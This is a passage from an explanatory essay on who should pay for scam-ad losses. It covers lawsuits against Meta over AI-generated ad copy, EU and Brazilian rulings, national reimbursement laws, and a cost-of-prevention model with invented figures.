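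Meta's terms state that it will "take appropriate action" against harmful conduct. In September 2025 the trial judge, Jeffrey White, ruled that Meta may have broken this promise if, as the plaintiffs allege, it told staff to ignore known scam accounts. He also refused to enforce a clause in which Meta disclaimed liability for other people's content.

Meta has appealed, arguing that its standards bind users rather than the company and that its terms describe only what it hopes to do, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, Goldman argues that judges who decide what action was "appropriate" will end up second-guessing moderation, which Section 230 was meant to prevent. MediaPost's *Judge Authorizes Fast Appeal In Battle Over Fake Facebook Ads* reports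 that White acknowledged other judges in his district had approached the question differently. The Ninth Circuit received arguments from both sides in 2026, and its decision could settle the disagreement.

Even if the plaintiffs win, Meta could rewrite its terms to remove the promises that the contract argument relies on. The argument also doesn't protect someone who sees a scam ad on a news site and has no agreement with the DSP that placed it.

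### Forrest v. Meta and who made the ad

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, is suing Meta over ads that have used his likeness to promote fake investments since 2019. He argues that Meta's tools helped create the ads by combining images, text and sound into the versions people were most likely to click. In June 2024 Judge Casey Pitts let him try to prove that Meta had been negligent, according to Stempel's *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest’s US lawsuit*.

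Missing evidence has since become central to the case. Meta failed to keep data showing what the finished ads looked like, although its duty to preserve evidence began in 2019. In August 2026 Pitts called this "gross negligence" but did not find that Meta had meant to cause harm, according to AFP's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026). Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) reports that the jury will have to assume that Meta's tools helped create every ad whose records are missing.

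That assumption may not be enough to remove Meta's immunity, because a platform loses its protection only if it contributed materially to what made the content illegal, and a tool that crops a photo adds nothing false. AFP expected a hearing on the immunity question by the end of 2026. Forrest is suing as the person impersonated, so a victory wouldn't automatically repay anyone who invested in the scams.

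Two rulings by another California judge, Richard Seeborg, show how much depends on what the tools did. Both cases concerned pump-and-dump schemes, in which scammers persuade people to buy a cheap share, then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. On 24 March 2026, Seeborg decided them in opposite ways:

- **Bouck v. Meta:** Investors alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the false text in the ads. Seeborg let the case continue, reasoning that the scammers supplied the idea but the language was "still the creation of Meta".
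- **Suddeth v. Meta:** People whom the ads impersonated complained that Meta's software had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 protects Meta when it distributes a lie that somebody else wrote.

Under this distinction, Meta is protected when scammers upload a finished deepfake of David Attenborough. It would have been more exposed to liability if Jeff Horwitz had been a real scammer and had accepted its AI's offer to advertise a "proven system". Victims could lose the same amount in both cases, so the test is a poor guide to who should pay, though it does give platforms a good reason to stop their tools from inventing claims.

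Seeborg also rejected Meta's argument that it couldn't have known about the fraud because software had reviewed the ads, pointing out that Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, thinks the judge moved too quickly past the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

The investors in Bouck lost anyway. A 1998 law bars most class actions under state law over false statements that led people to buy listed shares. To get past Section 230, the investors had argued that Meta made some of the false statements, and in June 2026 Seeborg ruled that this argument meant the 1998 law barred their case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. The schemes in those suits had cost investors nearly $30 million, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*.

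The 1998 law may not apply to three Americans who say they lost money to fake crypto schemes, because they apparently bought no listed shares. They sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta sued over crypto fraud* that Facebook and Instagram ads led them to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's AI tools can produce hundreds of versions of an ad and that Meta knew, or should have known, that the tools were helping scammers. The case is at an early stage, and the plaintiffs will have to show that Meta's tools contributed to the ads they saw.

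### Lawsuits by governments

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, in what its attorney general called the first such action over scams on Meta's platforms. According to the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice's *V.I. Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Meta to Protect Children*, Meta broke two local consumer protection laws by profiting from scam ads while assuring the public that it was fighting them. Part of the claim concerns Meta's own statements, which Meta can't excuse by pointing to content made by others.

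Meta denies the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case. On 1 September 2026, a judge was still considering whether the two sides should keep exchanging evidence while that request is pending (Simon, 2026, *Meta Seeks to Halt USVI Discovery Even After $18B Settlement*). The $18 billion settlement resolved other governments' claims about harm to children but left the scam claims open.

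The Virgin Islands is seeking penalties and Meta's profits from the alleged conduct, neither of which would necessarily reach victims. In its October 2026 lawsuit, Rhode Island also asks for refunds for consumers and a court-appointed monitor, Stanciuc reports. The state cites an ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and appeared in Meta's ad library in more than 2,000 versions.

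### Stricter rulings in the EU and Brazil

On 2 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian classified-ads site. Someone had posted an ad that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photos and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

The court held that Russmedia was responsible for the personal data in the ad. Before publication, such a site must identify ads containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, sex life or political opinions. It must then check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse the ad unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. The site can't use the usual protection for hosts to escape liability under data protection law.

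This amounts to an authority check, and the court imposed it on a fairly small business. But a video in which Attenborough recommends a crypto platform may contain no sensitive data. The ruling also protects the person shown, not the viewer who invests.

In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that courts must presume a platform is liable for illegal ads and paid promotions, even if nobody reported them. The platform can escape liability by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. Before the ruling, a platform was generally liable for users' posts only if it disobeyed a court order.

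A Brazilian victim therefore doesn't have to find out whether Meta's AI wrote the ad, which could be almost impossible without Meta's records. But the ruling didn't immediately make Meta as careful in Brazil as it was in Taiwan. Five months later, Horwitz was able to target Brazil with his scam-like ads.

### Laws that make companies repay victims

Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover $250. Some governments have instead decided in advance which companies must pay for the losses.

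| Law | Who pays | Which losses | Can ad platforms have to pay? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK reimbursement rule | The victim's bank and the bank that received the money, half each, up to £85,000 per claim | Transfers within the UK that a scammer tricked the victim into making | No | In force since 7 October 2024 |
| Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework | The bank if it failed in its duties; if not, the phone company if it failed; otherwise the victim | Phishing that leads to payments the victim didn't authorise | No | In force since 16 December 2024 |
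| EU Payment Services Regulation | The bank first; then a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up | Mainly losses to scammers who pose as the victim's bank | Yes, after a notice | Negotiators agreed the terms on 27 November 2025; the duties don't apply yet |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Banks, phone companies and platforms that break their duties | Losses that result from the breach | Yes | Law since February 2025; duties depend on the government designating each sector |

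Someone who transfers £5,000 to a fake investment firm's British bank account would normally get a refund under the UK rule. But if the scammer first persuades the victim to move the money to the victim's own account at a crypto exchange, the rule doesn't cover the loss, because it excludes transfers to accounts the victim controls. Singapore's framework would cover neither payment, since the victim authorised both.

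The EU regulation is the only one of the four that lets a bank recover a refund from a platform that ignored a warning. This gives banks a reason to report scam ads and platforms a reason to act on them. The regulation would help less with the Attenborough deepfake, because the scammer isn't posing as a bank. The bank will have nothing to recover unless it has to refund the victim for another reason, such as a failure in its own fraud checks.

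Australia plans to start with banks, phone companies, social media, paid search advertising and direct messaging. Victims will be able to complain about any of them to a single ombudsman. The initial list doesn't include DSPs or exchanges that serve news sites.

Meta estimated in an internal document that liability for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion, Carrier Management reports. That is more than four times what Meta expected to spend on verifying all its advertisers, not counting the revenue it would lose by doing so.

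### The argument from cheapest prevention

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should often place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to scam ads, the argument has four premises:

1. Scammers rarely repay their victims, so the law must either leave the loss with the victim or move it to a company.
2. A company that has to pay for losses will prevent them whenever prevention is cheaper.
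3. One company can prevent the losses more cheaply than anyone else.
4. Victims and companies can't easily arrange among themselves for that company to act.

If all four are true, making that company liable reduces the combined cost of scams and prevention, and nobody has to show that the company behaved badly.

The first premise is true of most investment scams. Meta's reaction to the threat of fines in Taiwan supports the second. The fourth is hard to dispute, because a reader who doesn't know which DSP is involved can't pay it to check its customers.

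The third premise is plausible for a platform that runs its own advertising chain, but much less certain in open display advertising, where each firm in the chain has different information.

### Five firms with partial knowledge

In this example, which uses invented figures, scam ads that pass through one chain will cost victims $1 million a year if nobody acts. Each of the five firms below could carry out one check, and the checks work independently.

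| Firm | What it knows | Yearly cost of its check | Share of losses the check prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Who the client says it is | $50,000 | 30% |
| DSP | The account's history, the ad and the link | $150,000 | 60% |
| SSP | The bid and the ad's code | $50,000 | 10% |
| Publisher | Readers' complaints | $100,000 | 5% |
| Victim's bank | The payment | $100,000 | 30% |

A firm that cares only about money will carry out its check if:

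s × p × L > c

Here s is the share of the losses the firm must pay, p is the share of losses its check prevents, L is the loss that would occur without the check, and c is the cost of the check. If the DSP must pay for all the losses, a $150,000 check saves it $600,000. If all five firms share the losses equally, the same check saves the DSP only $120,000, so it doesn't run the check.

Under notice-based liability, a firm pays only if someone reports an ad and the firm leaves it up. Suppose people report 60 per cent of the scams, victims have lost half the money by then, and handling the reports costs $20,000. Removing the reported ads would prevent 30 per cent of the losses.

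| Who is liable | Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; victims bear the loss | Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Publisher alone | Nobody | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Victim's bank alone | Bank | $100,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 |
| All five equally | Agency | $50,000 | $700,000 | $750,000 |
| Any firm that ignores a notice | The firm that gets the report | $20,000 | $700,000 | $720,000 |
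| DSP alone | DSP | $150,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |
| DSP 55%, agency 45% | DSP and agency | $200,000 | $280,000 | $480,000 |

Liability works best here when the two firms closest to the advertiser share it. The agency's check is worthwhile even after the DSP has done its own, because it prevents another $120,000 of losses and costs $50,000. If the agency bears 45 per cent of the losses, checking saves it $54,000, which is just enough to justify the cost. A DSP that was solely liable could get the same result by paying the agency to check its clients, if it could verify that the agency had done so.

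If the firms in the chain split losses equally, which seems fair, a firm with a one-fifth share will carry out a check only if it prevents losses of more than five times its cost. In a longer chain, each firm's share is smaller, so a check must prevent even larger losses before a firm will carry it out.

Notices are cheap, but they come too late for the first victims, and the table assumes that banned scammers don't return. If liability depends on what a firm knew, the firm may also prefer not to look. In The Register's *Malvertising*, the technology lawyer Mark Taylor said that ignorance "protects against liability", because a court is unlikely to find an ignorant firm negligent. Notices work better as an addition. If the DSP and the agency also removed reported ads, the total would fall to about $416,000, and the DSP's 55 per cent share would give it enough reason to remove them.

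Different figures could change the order. If the DSP's check cost $100,000 instead of $150,000, equal sharing would be enough to make the DSP run it. A legislator would need real estimates, and the firms that have them may exaggerate the cost of their own checks. A social network that runs its own ad chain avoids most of this problem, because it can divide the loss only with its resellers and the victim's bank.

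### Objections

**Platforms would reject honest ads.** Suppose a platform earns $50 from an ad that has a 5 per cent chance of being a scam, and a scam would cost victims $5,000. A liable platform expects to pay $250, so it rejects the ad. But if an honest ad is worth $400 to everyone involved, accepting ads with this risk brings an average benefit of $380. That exceeds the average loss of $250, so rejecting them does more harm than good.

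This is a serious problem if the platform can only accept or reject an ad. But if a $20 identity check reduced the chance of a scam to 0.5 per cent, the expected payment would fall to $25, and the platform could accept the ad and still make $5. A law could also excuse companies that did the required checks, although victims would then bear the losses from scams that got through.

**Small publishers couldn't afford liability.** A local newspaper can't inspect every ad its partners send, and one large claim could close it. In the example, the publisher's check costs more than it saves, so making the publisher solely liable prevents nothing. This is a good reason to make the DSP liable instead. A publisher could still have to pay if it ignored a report or chose partners that refused to check advertisers. The Russmedia ruling is harder to reconcile with this objection, because under it even a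 small classified-ads site may have to check some ads before publishing them.

**Banks and victims would take less care.** If a platform repaid every loss, a bank would have less reason to question a suspicious payment, and a customer might ignore its warning. The UK rule gives customers a reason to be careful by letting banks deduct up to £100 from a refund and refuse refunds to customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people. The EU regulation gives banks some reason to be careful, because a bank that has to refund a customer can recover the money only from a platform that had received a notice. Full refunds would probably affect victims' behaviour less than this objection implies, because someone who thinks an investment is genuine isn't counting on a refund.

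Scammers are often beyond the reach of courts, which is the main reason to consider making intermediaries liable. But an agency or DSP could also be a shell company with no money. A firm that can't pay has little reason to check anyone, and scammers would look for such firms.

The law could make the next firm in the chain pay when its customer can't. An SSP that might have to cover a foreign DSP's losses would probably demand a deposit or insurance before accepting its bids, much as banks do with risky shops that take card payments.
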